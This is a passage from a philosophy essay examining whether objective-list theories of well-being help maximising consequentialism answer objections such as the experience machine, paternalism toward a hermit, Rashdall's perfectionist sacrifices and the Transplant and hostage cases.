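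Roger Crisp's version removes the choice. One person leads a rich life in which she writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves other people. Another has exactly the same experiences on a machine. A hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good for the people living them, and most people seem to disagree. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the life outside the machine also contributes to the world, so moral approval may be distorting the comparison. When Rowland tested a similar pair of lives, more than 90% of subjects favoured the one in touch with reality, but the questionnaire didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. A list theorist can accept the common judgement, which a hedonist has to explain as a mistake. This favours the list, but less strongly than philosophers assumed when they treated the machine as a decisive refutation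 of hedonism.

### Contentment, push-pin and deception

Drugs can also produce pleasure at the expense of other goods. Suppose a city could add a safe drug to its water supply. Each resident would gain 10 units of pleasure but become less curious and less attached to other people, losing 6 units of knowledge and 7 of friendship. The hedonist has to add the drug, but the list theorist must not, because on the list theory each resident would be 3 units worse off.

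Deprivation sometimes has a similar effect, since people who have never had much may learn to be content with little. Suppose a girl's parents keep her out of school. If she stays at home, she will have 30 units of pleasure. If she goes to school, she will have 12 units of knowledge but only 27 of pleasure, because she will form some ambitions that she can't fulfil. If only the girl's good is at stake, a hedonist has to leave her at home, and a list theorist has to send her to school because 39 is more than 30. Hedonists can reply that education usually makes people happier and helps others as well, and in most real cases they are probably right. But their case for sending her to school depends on these effects, whereas the list theorist can say that ignorance is bad for the girl even if she never minds it.

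Bentham held that push-pin, a children's game, is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Mill, as Scarre explains, thought that reading poetry contributes much more fully to happiness than eating caviar does. Mill also claimed that developing one's character is a major source of happiness. Scarre objects that it seems to make people happy only because they already value it for its own sake, so it must have some value besides the happiness it brings. A list theorist can accept this. If an evening of push-pin gives someone 6 units of pleasure, and an evening of poetry gives her 4 units of pleasure and 5 of aesthetic appreciation, the poetry is better for her. But neither Hooker nor Fletcher lists the appreciation of beauty, so they would have to credit poetry with some other good to rank it above push-pin.

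Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman dies believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they have all deceived him for their own gain. Since he never finds out, a hedonist has to conclude, as with Hooker's sleuth, that the deception did him no harm. On the longer list, it may have deprived him of 15 units of friendship and 3 of knowledge.

The list theorist can therefore say that the deception was bad for him, but she can't yet say that it was wrong. If 20 people each gained 1 unit by deceiving him, they gained 20 units in total, more than the 18 he lost. The same limit applies to Rashdall's account of lying, which Skelton (2016), in *Rashdall, Hastings*, finds plausible. Rashdall thought lying undermines the love and communication of truth, and so hinders valuable intellectual activity. But his view still permits lying to save a life or to promote a greater truth.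 One person may therefore have to believe something false so that others can know more.

### Sadistic spectators and the rebuilding test

Suppose that 10,000 people would each gain 1 unit of pleasure from watching a man die under torture, and that he would lose 50 units. Nobody else would hear of it, and the spectators would be no crueller afterwards. By the hedonist's count, torturing the man produces 9,950 more units than sparing him, so the maximising rule requires it.

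Adding goods to a list does not by itself change this. Hooker and Fletcher both count pleasure as a good, so the spectators' enjoyment would still count. To avoid the verdict, the theorist has to leave sadistic pleasure off the list. Skelton reports an argument from Rashdall that supports doing so: people think certain pleasures bad even when they threaten no harm, which a hedonist finds hard to explain. If pleasure in another person's suffering benefits nobody, the spectators gain nothing, the victim loses 50 units, and the rule forbids the torture.

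Such pleasure may still benefit the person who feels it. Someone could make a sadist's life worse by spoiling his fun, which suggests that the fun was good for him. A theorist who finds this convincing can count sadistic pleasure as a benefit but deny that it makes an outcome better. She would then be giving up welfarism instead of changing her list, but the result is the same because 10,000 units still drop out of the total.

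Suppose that instead of the spectators there are 10,000 people who each gain 1 unit of important knowledge from an experiment that kills the man. The experiment reveals how human memory works, and no other method would. Nobody enjoys his death, and many are sorry about it. The gain is again 10,000 units and the loss 50, so the rule requires the experiment because the net gain is still 9,950 units.

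The list theorist could try to exclude this gain too, by saying that knowledge does not benefit anyone if researchers got it by killing an innocent person. This seems implausible, because it implies that a student who learned how memory works from a textbook gained nothing if the discovery involved such a killing. The restriction also relies on the judgement that the killing was wrong, whereas a theorist can identify sadistic pleasure as pleasure in suffering without deciding whether anyone has acted wrongly. A list with that restriction would no longer specify the good independently of the right, which Rawls's definition of a teleological theory requires.

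The two cases suggest a general test. An objection to a theory is about its list only if nobody can rebuild it from goods on the new list. Rebuilding it means keeping the distribution of gains and losses much the same but replacing every gain the new list excludes with one it recognises. If the verdict still seems wrong for the same reason, changing the list has not answered the objection.

| Original objection | Rebuilt with listed goods | What remains of it |
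|---|---|---|
| A life on the experience machine lacks something important. | The machine supplies real friends, knowledge and achievements. | Little or nothing |
| An official may connect a whole town by force. | An official forces the town into a way of life with more friendship and knowledge. | The objection to force |
| People may deceive a man for pleasure if he never finds out. | People deceive him in a study that gives thousands of others important knowledge. | The objection to using him |
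| A crowd may have a man tortured to death for entertainment. | Researchers kill him for knowledge that benefits as many people. | The objection to killing him |

The test can divide an objection into parts. Killing a man for entertainment seems worse than killing him for knowledge, so some of the horror at the spectators must be about their pleasure, and excluding sadistic pleasure from the list answers that part. The rest of the objection may concern aggregation or the choice rule, and the test doesn't settle which. Many people dislike weighing small gains to thousands against the loss of a life, and they may object to the experiment for that reason rather than because it involves killing. That complaint would not apply to Transplant, where each of the five patients stands to gain as much as Chuck would lose. A theorist could also hold that no amount of knowledge outweighs a life, but that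 would be a claim about priority among goods, not an addition to the list.

### Forcing friends on a hermit

In the examples so far, the longer list has mostly ruled out things that a hedonist would have to do. It can also require interference that hedonism forbids. Imagine a hermit who lives contentedly in a hut in the woods. A social worker can close the hut and move him to a village, where he would make friends. The hermit would gain 8 units of friendship, but lose 3 of pleasure, because he likes solitude, and 2 of autonomy. Nobody else would gain or lose, and the social worker could not do more good elsewhere.

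| | Pleasure | Friendship | Autonomy | Total effect of moving him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | −3 | not counted | not counted | −3 |
| List theorist | −3 | +8 | −2 | +3 |

A hedonist social worker has to leave him in his hut, but one who accepts the longer list has to move him against his wishes. If we consider the list alone, Fletcher is right that others may not foist a good on someone merely because it would benefit him. But adding the maximising rule makes any net benefit of 3 units compulsory when no available act does better.

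Hedonism can require paternalism too. If the hermit would be 3 units happier in the village, the hedonist would have to force him to move there. If he would also lose 4 units of autonomy and make no real friends there, the list theorist would have to leave him alone. So a longer list does not always require more coercion, but it can require people to undergo changes they don't want and will never enjoy.

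Coercion can help a person make friends, even though friendship depends on affection that people give freely. The social worker only has to force the man to move. Compulsory schooling works similarly. The law makes children attend, and some come to love reading or make lifelong friends, although no law could have ordered them to.

Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people are usually the best judges of their own good, which gives maximisers a practical reason not to interfere. Officials make mistakes about other people's lives, and people resent being managed. This reason is probably weaker for a list theorist than for a hedonist. A hermit is likely to know better than a social worker how much he enjoys solitude. But if friendship is good for people whatever they think of it, he has no special authority on how much he is missing.

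Also, in any real town the social worker could do more good by visiting lonely people who want company, so under the maximising rule she should do that instead. This would protect most real hermits, but only because other people need her more. A hermit in a town where everyone else was doing well would not be protected.

The verdict depends on the weight of autonomy. If moving him took away more than 5 units of autonomy instead of 2, it would do more harm than good. This example doesn't settle whether a list theorist can give autonomy enough weight to protect people in general.

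### Goods that benefit only people who appreciate them

Many philosophers would say the mistake is crediting the hermit with 8 units of friendship, because friends do a man no good if he doesn't care about having them. Peter Railton thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a person's good might leave him entirely cold, even if he were rational and aware. Kagan has explored a hybrid theory on which well-being consists in enjoying things that are objectively good. Rashdall accepted a similar condition. Skelton notes that Rashdall took every valuable state of consciousness to contain some pleasure, but did not infer that all its value came from the pleasure.

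On a theory of this kind, the list specifies which things are worth appreciating, and a person benefits from them only to the extent that he appreciates them. If the hermit is indifferent to his new neighbours, he gains none of the 8 units of friendship. He would then lose 3 units of pleasure and 2 of autonomy by being moved and gain nothing, so the social worker must leave him alone. The list theorist can also still explain what is missing from life in the experience machine, since its user enjoys herself but has no real friends to appreciate.

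The appreciation requirement makes it harder to say what is wrong with adaptation to deprivation. The girl who stays at home has learned not to miss an education. Given her present attitudes, she would lose 3 units of pleasure by going to school and gain nothing in return. A list theorist will naturally reply that she would come to value what she learned. That seems right, and it would be strange to judge whether she is deprived by attitudes that deprivation produced. But the same reply could be made about the hermit, who might also come to value his friends after enough persuasion or pressure.

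A maximiser can act on that possibility. Suppose treatment would make the hermit appreciate company but take away a further 3 units of his autonomy. He would then get the full 8 units of friendship, though he would still miss his solitude a little and have 1 unit less pleasure than he had in the hut. Subtracting that unit and the 5 units of autonomy he loses in total leaves him 2 units better off, so the social worker has to treat him. Maximising hedonism forbids the treatment because he ends up with less pleasure. The appreciation requirement ruled out moving the hermit while he was indifferent to company, but combined with the maximising rule it gives the social worker a reason to change what he cares about, which may be a worse intrusion than closing his hut.

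A defender of the requirement could insist that appreciation counts only if it is the person's own. She then needs to explain which influences would prevent it from being so. If she excludes wrongful influences, her theory of well-being depends on a theory of right action. She could instead exclude influences that bypass a person's reasoning, as drugs and hypnosis do, whether or not they are wrong. That would rule out the social worker's treatment, but the social worker could still make him spend a year in the village with patient and honest neighbours who gave him good reasons to like it there. Parents and teachers shape what children appreciate in much the same way, and few people think the results are worthless to the children. A definition strict enough to exclude the compulsory year would probably exclude much of ordinary education too.

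The appreciation requirement therefore helps most where people's attitudes are fixed or very hard to change. Where they are easy to change, its defenders need another reason why the social worker may not change them. They could say that she has no right to, but that would be a constraint on her actions, not a claim about what benefits the hermit.

### Sacrificing many people for the higher goods of a few

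If some goods on a list are worth much more than others, maximising well-being can require the reverse of the sacrifice in Transplant, with many people losing so that a few can gain.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls discusses a strict form of perfectionism whose only principle is that a society should arrange its institutions and people's duties to achieve as much human excellence as possible in art, science and culture. He connects it with Nietzsche's idea that humanity should work to produce great individuals. His example of a highly perfectionist claim is that the ancient Greeks' achievements in philosophy, science and art justified slavery, assuming that slavery was necessary for them. Rawls argues that people choosing principles without knowing their own position in society would reject strict perfectionism, because they might lose their religious or other liberties under it.

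A utilitarian with an objective list has more to say against slavery than a strict perfectionist does, because she counts what happens to the slaves. She can count their lost autonomy, friendships and self-respect as well as their pain. If 1,000 slaves lose 30 units each, their total loss is 30,000, and 50 philosophers would each have to gain more than 600 units to outweigh it. But philosophy and poetry benefit people long after their authors die. If each later reader gains 1 unit, more than 30,000 readers would outweigh the slaves' loss, even without counting the philosophers' gains. She can deny that the Greeks needed slaves to write philosophy, and she may well be right. But if she grants that they did, and the figures are correct, she has no objection under the maximising rule.

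Rashdall used racist assumptions to draw a conclusion of this kind from his own theory. In the first volume of *The Theory of Good and Evil*, he argued that a higher life for a relatively small number of white people would require the sacrifice of the lower well-being, and perhaps ultimately the existence, of countless Chinese and Black people. He counted virtue, intellectual activity, affection and pleasure as goods. According to *Utilitarian Ethics*, he was not really a utilitarian, because he did not take pleasure or happiness as the criterion of value. But he kept the rule of producing the most good, and his argument depends on both that rule and the claim that some people's lives contain higher goods than others'.

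Rashdall's premise that whole races can live only lower lives is false, and without it his theory does not support his conclusion about race. But the argument needs no premise about race to work against other groups. Even if everyone is born with the same potential, some people are better placed to acquire knowledge or achieve something because of their schooling, health or luck. Suppose a government can fund either a clinic that relieves the chronic pain of 1,000 labourers or an academy for 20 gifted students.

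| Option | Pleasure, including relief from pain | Knowledge and achievement | Total for the list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Academy | 20 × 20 = 400 | 20 × 280 = 5,600 | 6,000 |

A hedonist compares 5,000 with 400 and has to choose the clinic, while the list theorist has to choose the academy. If the figures were the same, the list theorist would also have to close an existing clinic to pay for the academy.

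Hedonists face a similar problem in principle. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more pleasure from other people's sacrifices than they lose. A hedonistic utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. No such being is known to exist, but governments do choose between clinics and academies. By giving great weight to knowledge and achievement, the list theorist makes it more likely that a few people's gains will exceed many people's losses in ordinary circumstances.

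Rashdall's theory limited such sacrifices. He ranked virtue above intellectual activity, and intellectual activity above mere pleasure, but he allowed a large enough amount of a lower good to outweigh a smaller amount of a higher one. In the example, 1,201 labourers would be enough to save the clinic. According to Skelton, Rashdall also used the value of kindliness and love to explain why people condemn killing the old, the sick or the insane when their existence burdens the community. This explanation protects these people only as long as the good of treating them with kindliness and love outweighs what others would gain from their deaths.

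Rashdall agreed with common sense that a society should give up a very small amount of good for much greater equality. He thought a distribution was too abstract to be good in itself, so he counted the will to distribute justly, a virtue, as a good instead. Skelton objects that if equal distributions have no value, it is hard to see why a will to produce them should have any, especially since Rashdall elsewhere held that virtue gets its value from promoting things worth having. Rashdall could have appealed instead to the kindness a government shows by preventing extreme hardship. To justify the clinic in the example, that kindness would have to be worth more than 1,000 units, a sixth of the good the academy would produce.

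## Putting autonomy, virtue and rights on the list

Rashdall tried to protect the labourers by counting the government's kindness as a good. It seems more direct to count what a sacrifice does to the person sacrificed. Killing Chuck produced the greater total because each patient would lose the same future as he would. But the patients would die of organ failure, whereas Chuck would die because a doctor he trusted overrode his refusal and used his body to save others. Many people would call being treated this way a misfortune in its own right, on top of the years he loses. If it belongs on the list as a grave loss, a maximising consequentialist may be able to spare him without changing her rule.

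List theorists have some reason to take this seriously, because they already count losses that people never notice. If Kagan's businessman was worse off because his family only pretended to love him, Chuck could be worse off because a doctor used him for spare parts, even if he was under anaesthetic throughout. A hedonist can't say this, because Chuck feels nothing either way. *Utility and Rights* (Frey 1984) sets out the critics' complaint that classical utilitarians have no direct reason against killing. Such utilitarians can count the effects on other people and the pleasure lost, but a new person with an equally pleasant life would make up for the lost pleasure. Someone who counts being killed as a loss in itself has a direct reason, which concerns the person who dies.

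### Brink's objective utilitarianism

David Brink developed the fullest version of this approach in *Objective Utilitarianism*, a chapter of his book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). Schultz's *Perfectionism and the Common Good*, a review of a later book by Brink, quotes the theory's definition of goodness as human welfare, objectively conceived, and of rightness as the maximisation of that welfare. Brink thus changed the theory of well-being and kept the maximising rule, although he also expressed sympathy for theories that do without it.

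Brink (1992), in *Mill's Deliberative Utilitarianism*, found a similar theory in Mill. On his reading, happiness consists mainly in the exercise of a person's rational capacities, and this explains how Mill could give a strong utilitarian defence of a right to certain liberties. Brink expands on this explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*. Rights protect pre-eminent goods, which matter far more to a happy life than other goods do. Rights therefore "trump" lesser goods, in the sense that respecting a right will produce more good than violating it for the sake of something lesser.

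This gives Chuck real protection against people who want to kill him for entertainment or convenience, but not against the doctor, because the patients need Chuck's organs to live. Brink says rights do not trump comparably important goods. A utilitarian should treat such cases as conflicts of rights and settle them by the principle of utility. Chuck's capacity to run his own life is a pre-eminent good, but each patient has the same capacity and will lose it by dying.

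Brink's approach gives a better argument against coercion. If people's good consists largely in running their own lives, it is hard to benefit them by bypassing their judgement. The social worker would therefore find it harder to benefit the hermit than the figures in that example imply. But Brink concedes that Mill may still have no successful argument against paternalism.

Valuing autonomy can even be a reason to coerce. Mill would not allow a man to sell himself into slavery, because the man would be using his liberty to give up all future use of it. Suppose stopping him takes away 10 units of his autonomy and slavery would take away 40. If we double the weight of autonomy, the losses become 20 and 80, and the net gain from stopping him rises from 30 units to 60. Brink regards stopping him as a principled exception to Mill's ban on paternalism, and the exception seems right. But the case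 shows that giving autonomy more weight does not always protect a person's choices.

Brink's reading of Mill is controversial. Skorupski, in *Mill’s Progressive Principles*, thinks that Mill was a consistent hedonist who valued developing people's capacities because doing so makes better pleasures available. He adds that Mill's views about liberty and democracy are much the same on either reading. If he is right, Mill's defence of liberty doesn't depend on replacing pleasure with something else.

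Brink also claimed that an objective account of welfare makes utilitarianism less demanding. Critics complain that the maximising rule requires people to give up too much for strangers. According to Hooker's *Brink, Kagan, Utilitarianism and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), Brink answered by combining the objective account with the two-level distinction between a standard of rightness and a method of deciding. Brink also held that an objective account can give people self-interested reasons to meet the moral claims of others, an idea he compared to views in Plato and Aristotle. If so, people who help strangers lose less than they seem to.

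Hooker argues that Brink's arguments fail and that rule utilitarianism is considerably less demanding. He does not object to objective lists as such, since he has proposed one himself. A simple example suggests why a list might not make the maximising rule less demanding. Suppose a volunteer loses 4 units of pleasure by spending an evening working for a charity, and a stranger gains 3. The maximising rule does not require the work. If generosity is on the list and is worth 2 units to the volunteer, her net loss falls to 2, and the rule now requires the work. Adding generosity to the list reduces her loss from each evening but requires her to give up evenings she could otherwise have kept.

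Even if Brink is right about self-sacrifice, Chuck is not sacrificing himself. He might gain something by volunteering, but he has refused, and the doctor can't make him generous by operating on him.

### How bad being killed would have to be

To protect Chuck from the doctor, the theorist needs a loss that only Chuck would suffer. Let *v* be the extra badness of violating Chuck's rights by killing him, beyond the well-being he loses by dying. If *L* is 50 for each of the six, killing him gives a total of 5*L* − *v* and refraining gives *L*. The maximising rule therefore forbids the killing only if *v* exceeds 4*L*, which is 200.

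To stop the doctor killing one person to save *n* patients, *v* must exceed (*n* − 1)*L*, so any *v* above zero is enough when there is only one patient. With *v* at 201, she must spare Chuck if five patients need his organs but kill him if six do. Frey describes a similar pattern in preference utilitarianism, which counts the satisfaction of desires instead of pleasure. The victim's desire to go on living counts further against killing him, but strong enough desires on the other side can outweigh it.

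The theorist could make *v* so large that no realistic number of patients would be enough. But she then has to apply *v* to killings by anyone. Suppose a paramedic has time either to stop a murder or to deliver medicine to five people who will otherwise die of a disease. With *v* at 201, stopping the murder saves 50 units of well-being and avoids 201 of extra badness, a total of 251. Delivering the medicine saves 250. On this theory, the paramedic has to let the five die, although most people would probably want her to save them.

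Changing the figures cannot remove this difficulty. The rule protects Chuck from *n* patients when *v* is greater than (*n* − 1)*L*, or equivalently when *L* + *v* is greater than *nL*. Stopping one murder does more good than saving *n* people from disease under exactly the same condition. To protect Chuck from a hundred patients, the theorist therefore has to let a hundred people die of disease to stop one murder. She might say that Chuck's case is worse than an ordinary murder because a doctor betrays him, but the murderer whom the paramedic could stop might also be a doctor stealing organs.

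### Bad for Chuck, or simply bad

If *v* is a loss of well-being, being killed must be very bad for the person killed. Hooker's test of comparing two possible lives makes this hard to believe. Suppose a relative painlessly poisons a woman an hour before she would have died of a stroke in her sleep at eighty. Perhaps the murder makes her life go a little worse. But if *v* is 201 and her life from forty to eighty contains 50 units of well-being, it would have been better for her to die of an illness at forty than to live those forty years and be murdered at the end. Hardly anyone would choose the earlier death for her sake.

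The example allows that being killed is worse for people than dying of an illness, perhaps by 5 or 10 units. But a loss of that size would protect Chuck only if a single patient needed his organs.

The theorist could say instead that the killing makes the outcome worse without making Chuck's life worse. Some consequentialists treat rights violations as bad and weigh them against happiness and other values. They give up welfarism, as Moore did, because on their view two outcomes can be equally good for everyone yet differ in value if only one contains a violation.

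Once *v* is an impersonal value, however, the case for sparing Chuck no longer depends on the objective list, because a hedonist about well-being can add the same *v* to her ranking of outcomes. If each remaining life contains 40 units of pleasure, she compares 200 − *v* with 40 and spares Chuck when *v* is above 160. She doesn't need to count friendship or knowledge, and she can still hold that only pleasure benefits anyone.

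The three-outcome argument for killing Chuck relied on the Pareto principle to rank Kill above Swap, and counting *v* in either way blocks that step. If being killed is an extra loss to Chuck, Kill is worse for him than Swap, in which he dies without anyone killing him. If the killing is impersonally bad, the Pareto principle itself is in doubt, since an outcome could be worse for nobody and still be worse overall.

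### Killing one person to prevent five murders

A variant of Transplant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy closes that gap. The five patients need organs because someone tried to murder each of them. If they die, there will be five killings, but if the doctor cuts up Chuck, there will be only one. Killing him gives 5*L* − *v*, and refraining gives *L* − 5*v*. The difference in favour of killing is 4(*L* + *v*), which is 1,004 units when *v* is 201 and only 200 without *v*. So the more weight the theorist gives *v* to protect Chuck, the stronger her reason to kill him in this case.

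She can reply that the doctor is too late to prevent these violations, because the attackers have already shot or poisoned their victims. If *v* belongs to the attack and not to the death that follows, all five violations remain even if the doctor saves the victims. They therefore don't affect the comparison between the doctor's options, and killing Chuck is again wrong when *v* exceeds 200.

The case therefore needs murderers who have not yet acted. Suppose a gang wants Chuck dead and will murder five hostages tomorrow unless the doctor kills him today. She knows that the gang will keep its word and that nothing else can save the hostages.

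| Why the five would die | Total if she kills Chuck | Total if she refrains | Advantage of killing | With *v* = 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 5*L* − *v* | *L* | 4*L* − *v* | −1 |
| Past attacks, with *v* counted at the attack | 5*L* − 6*v* | *L* − 5*v* | 4*L* − *v* | −1 |
| Murders planned for tomorrow | 5*L* − *v* | *L* − 5*v* | 4(*L* + *v*) | 1,004 |

This conclusion holds however large *v* is, and whether *v* is a loss to Chuck or an impersonal bad. The hostages are Ann, Ben, Cass, Dan and Eve. If Ann and Chuck again swap places, the gang kills Chuck and the other four hostages, and Ann survives. That outcome is as good as the one in which Chuck survives and the gang kills all five hostages. But it is worse than the one in which the doctor kills Chuck, because Chuck dies by violence either way and the other four live if the doctor kills him. So the best outcome is the one in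 which she kills him, provided that a killing by the doctor is no worse than a killing by the gang.

Nozick had already described the general problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, he called the aim of minimising total rights violations, weighted by their seriousness, a "utilitarianism of rights". In the original Transplant, this aim protects Chuck better than any finite *v* does. Killing him violates a right, and if the patients have no right to his organs, letting them die violates none, however many there are. But anyone with this aim would have to punish an innocent man, as McCloskey's sheriff does, whenever that would stop a mob from violating more rights.

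Nozick thought of rights as limits on what people may do in pursuing any goal, including the goal of reducing violations. The University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019) raises a challenge: if we care about such a limit, why not care how often people violate it? The hostages have rights too, and each of them could ask why violating hers should count for less than violating Chuck's. A consequentialist can therefore consistently accept the verdict in the hostage case and maintain that killing Chuck is wrong when the five are dying of disease. But most people think the doctor may not kill one person even to prevent five other killings, and no value of *v* yields that judgement.

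Philip Pettit's contrast between promoting a value and honouring it helps explain why. Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, no matter who realises it, while honouring it means respecting it in one's own conduct. Someone who promotes peace might fight a short war to prevent a longer one, which someone who honours peace would refuse to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the contrast to describe the common view that the doctor should honour life by not taking it, even if more people will then die.

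Suppose a maximiser adds honouring life to her list of goods. She promotes whatever is on the list, so she would have to kill Chuck if that would get five other doctors to honour life. She could treat her own killings as worse than other people's, but that would change the standpoint of evaluation rather than the list, because she would then rank outcomes differently from an observer.

### The doctor's virtue

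We can also count the killing as a loss to the doctor. If virtue is good for the person who has it, as Fletcher thinks, a doctor who kills her patient may make her own life worse.

Fritts, in *Well-Being and Moral Constraints*, gives some reasons to think that this loss could be large. Her main example is Jill, a cannibal who has spent ten years learning to catch, kill and cook people, and who has friends with the same interest. According to Daniel Hausman's theory of well-being, which Fritts criticises, Jill flourishes if she has built a coherent life around cannibalism that is rich in other goods. Fritts objects that a person can't trade away moral conduct without losing many other goods that depend on it. Most killers would suffer from guilt and find it hard to keep close relationships. Killers who felt no remorse would be out of touch with reality and less likely to improve. She concludes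 that doing wrong never makes people flourish, though they may flourish despite it.

Suppose the doctor also has 50 units of well-being ahead of her and would lose all of it by killing Chuck. Killing him would leave a total of 250, all of it in the patients' lives, while refraining would leave 100, her 50 and Chuck's. Killing him would still produce 150 more. Her loss would have to exceed 200 to change the verdict, which is more than four times the value of the rest of her life. Fritts's argument doesn't imply a loss that large, because Fritts is asking what can benefit a wrongdoer, not what makes an act wrong.

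It may still be possible to lose more than the rest of one's life is worth. Fritts discusses Foot's example of letters from prisoners awaiting execution for opposing the Nazis. She suggests that by refusing to give in, the prisoners did as well as anyone could in their circumstances. If so, each of them would have lost more by collaborating than the 50 units they lost by dying. But this doesn't show that they would have lost more than 200. The example also depends on collaborating being wrong, because refusing would not have shown the same virtue if collaborating had been right.

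Even if the doctor's loss were large enough to make killing Chuck wrong on balance, it would be the wrong explanation of why she shouldn't kill him. Killing Chuck seems wrong because of what it does to him, and the damage to her character seems to follow from that. Counting her virtue also wouldn't protect him if killing him would stop five other doctors from each murdering a patient. Five doctors would keep their virtue while only she lost hers, so a maximiser who gave virtue great weight would have an even stronger reason to kill him.

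### Which killings count as violations

The theorist also has to say which killings carry *v*. She could include every intentional killing of someone who has not consented. That definition doesn't presuppose a theory of right action, but it includes too much. Suppose a man is about to murder a woman, and she can save herself only by killing him. Whichever of them dies, the outcome contains one death and one *v*. If he has slightly more well-being ahead of him than she does, the rule requires her to let him kill her.

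She could exclude people who threaten others. This deals with the attacker, still without presupposing a full theory of right action. But it is hard to see why being killed should be less bad for someone merely because he was threatening another person. The exclusion makes more sense as a claim about who has a right not to be killed than as a claim about what is bad for people. It also doesn't help Chuck in the hostage case, since neither he nor the hostages threaten anyone.

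If the theorist instead says that *v* applies only to wrongful killings, her reasoning is circular. To rank the outcomes, she needs to know whether killing Chuck is wrong, but under the maximising rule she can know that only after ranking them. In the original Transplant with *v* at 201, she can consistently conclude either that killing Chuck is wrong or that it is not.

- Suppose that killing him is wrong. It then carries *v*, and the total is 250 − 201 = 49. Refraining gives 50, so killing him is not the best act, and it is wrong as supposed.
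- Suppose that killing him is right. It then carries no *v*, and the total is 250. Refraining gives 50, so killing him is the best act, and it is right as supposed.

If *v* is 100, only the second answer is consistent. If we suppose that killing Chuck is wrong, the killing still totals 150, which makes it the best act and therefore right. So if *v* is 200 or less, the theory requires the doctor to kill him, and if *v* is higher, the theory doesn't settle the matter. No value of *v* makes the theory forbid the killing unless the theorist assumes from the start that it is wrong.

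Virtue faces the same objection if it is a disposition to act rightly. The theorist could avoid the circularity by listing benevolence instead, since she can recognise it without first deciding which acts are right. But a doctor who kills Chuck out of concern for five dying patients may be as benevolent as one who refuses.

She could also base her account of wrongful killing on something else, such as the view that Chuck owns his body and nobody may take it without his consent. Her reasoning is no longer circular, but she has used a theory of right action to decide what goes on her list, so her view is no longer teleological in Rawls's sense. She also knows that killing Chuck is wrong before she has counted anyone's well-being.

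Frey asks what anyone gains by remaining a utilitarian if constraints on the theory make its practical verdicts match a rights theorist's. A consequentialist who puts rights on the list could answer that counting violations lets her weigh them against one another and against other losses, which she has to do somehow when rights conflict. But the same weighing requires her to kill Chuck when the gang threatens five hostages.

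## Priority among goods, incomparable goods and other ways of adding up lives

So far the doctor has mostly added up all the goods in everyone's lives into a single sum. A list theorist doesn't have to combine them that way. She could rank some goods absolutely above others, deny that certain goods are comparable, value a whole differently from the sum of its parts, or give extra weight to people who are badly off. These proposals change only how goods are combined. If one of them protected Chuck, a maximising consequentialist could spare him without counting the killing itself as a loss.

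### Goods that no amount of another good outweighs

One good has lexical priority over another if no amount of the second outweighs any amount of the first. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second letter only when the first letters match. Suppose a doctor gives autonomy lexical priority over everything else on her list. She compares outcomes by how much autonomy they contain, and looks at pleasure, knowledge and friendship only to break ties.

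Ranking autonomy first answers some objections that a longer list could not. The 10,000 spectators would gain pleasure from a man's death, and the memory researchers would give 10,000 people knowledge, but in each case the victim would lose decades of running his own life. The rule therefore forbids both killings, however many people would benefit. The theorist doesn't have to deny that sadistic pleasure is good for the sadist.

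In Transplant, however, the patients stand to lose the same good as Chuck. If each person's future contains 10 units of autonomy, killing Chuck saves 50 units and loses 10, so the doctor has to kill him without needing to consider the other goods.

Lexical priority can even make Chuck less safe. Under the longer list, the doctor spared him when he alone had close friends and important research, worth another 180 units, because he stood to lose 220 units and the patients 200 between them. If each of the six futures also contains 1 unit of autonomy, the totals become 221 and 205, and by simple addition she still spares him. But if autonomy comes first, she compares the patients' 5 units of autonomy with his 1 and kills him, however much his friends and research are worth.

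The ranking would protect Chuck only if the higher-ranked item were at stake on his side alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a view that gives lexical priority to avoiding rights violations. This is a form of the utilitarianism of rights, so it protects Chuck in the original Transplant but not in the hostage case.

Part of the appeal of absolute priority comes from cases like T. M. Scanlon's, which Chappell and Meissner (2023) discuss in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and rescuers can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that many people are enjoying. It seems that they should help him however many people are watching. Parfit suggested that we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers, and benefits to worse-off people have greater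 moral weight. But if the extra weight is finite, the enjoyment of a large enough audience would still outweigh his pain.

Parfit also argued against a rule that puts one large benefit ahead of any number of small ones. Suppose we can give one person an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute, and we always choose the year. In a community of just over a million people, making this choice once for each member gives everyone one more year. Choosing the minutes every time would have given everyone about two more years, since a year contains roughly half a million minutes. The rule therefore leaves everyone worse off than they could have been.

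This argument is less effective against priority between different goods. Minutes of life add up to years, but no number of games of push-pin adds up to a friendship, so a list theorist can reasonably keep lexical priority for a few goods. But that priority has no bearing on a choice between one person's share of those goods and five people's.

### Incomparable outcomes

Some theorists say instead that certain comparisons have no answer. Heathwood (2015) explains in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* that two goods are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Small improvements help distinguish this from equality. If a life as a philosophy professor and a life as a journalist were exactly equal in value, a slightly better life as a professor would be better than the journalist's. Many people doubt that so small an improvement would make the professor's life the better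 one, which suggests that the two lives were not equal to begin with. James Griffin calls such cases rough equality, Joseph Raz calls them incomparability, and Ruth Chang calls them parity. The three notions differ, but on all of them neither option is better and the two are not exactly equal.

What the doctor may do then depends on the wording of the choice rule. Amartya Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which is one that no other option is better than. If every outcome has a number, the optimal and maximal options are the same. But if Kill and Refrain are incomparable, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

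A rule that permits only optimal acts would make the doctor act wrongly whatever she did. Some consequentialists accept such dilemmas, while others take them as a reason to reject incomparability. Maximising act consequentialism, as defined at the start, requires only that no available act have a better outcome, so it permits the doctor either to spare Chuck or to kill him. Neither rule makes killing him wrong and sparing him right. John Finnis does use incommensurable goods to argue for prohibitions, but he adds principles about how people may choose.

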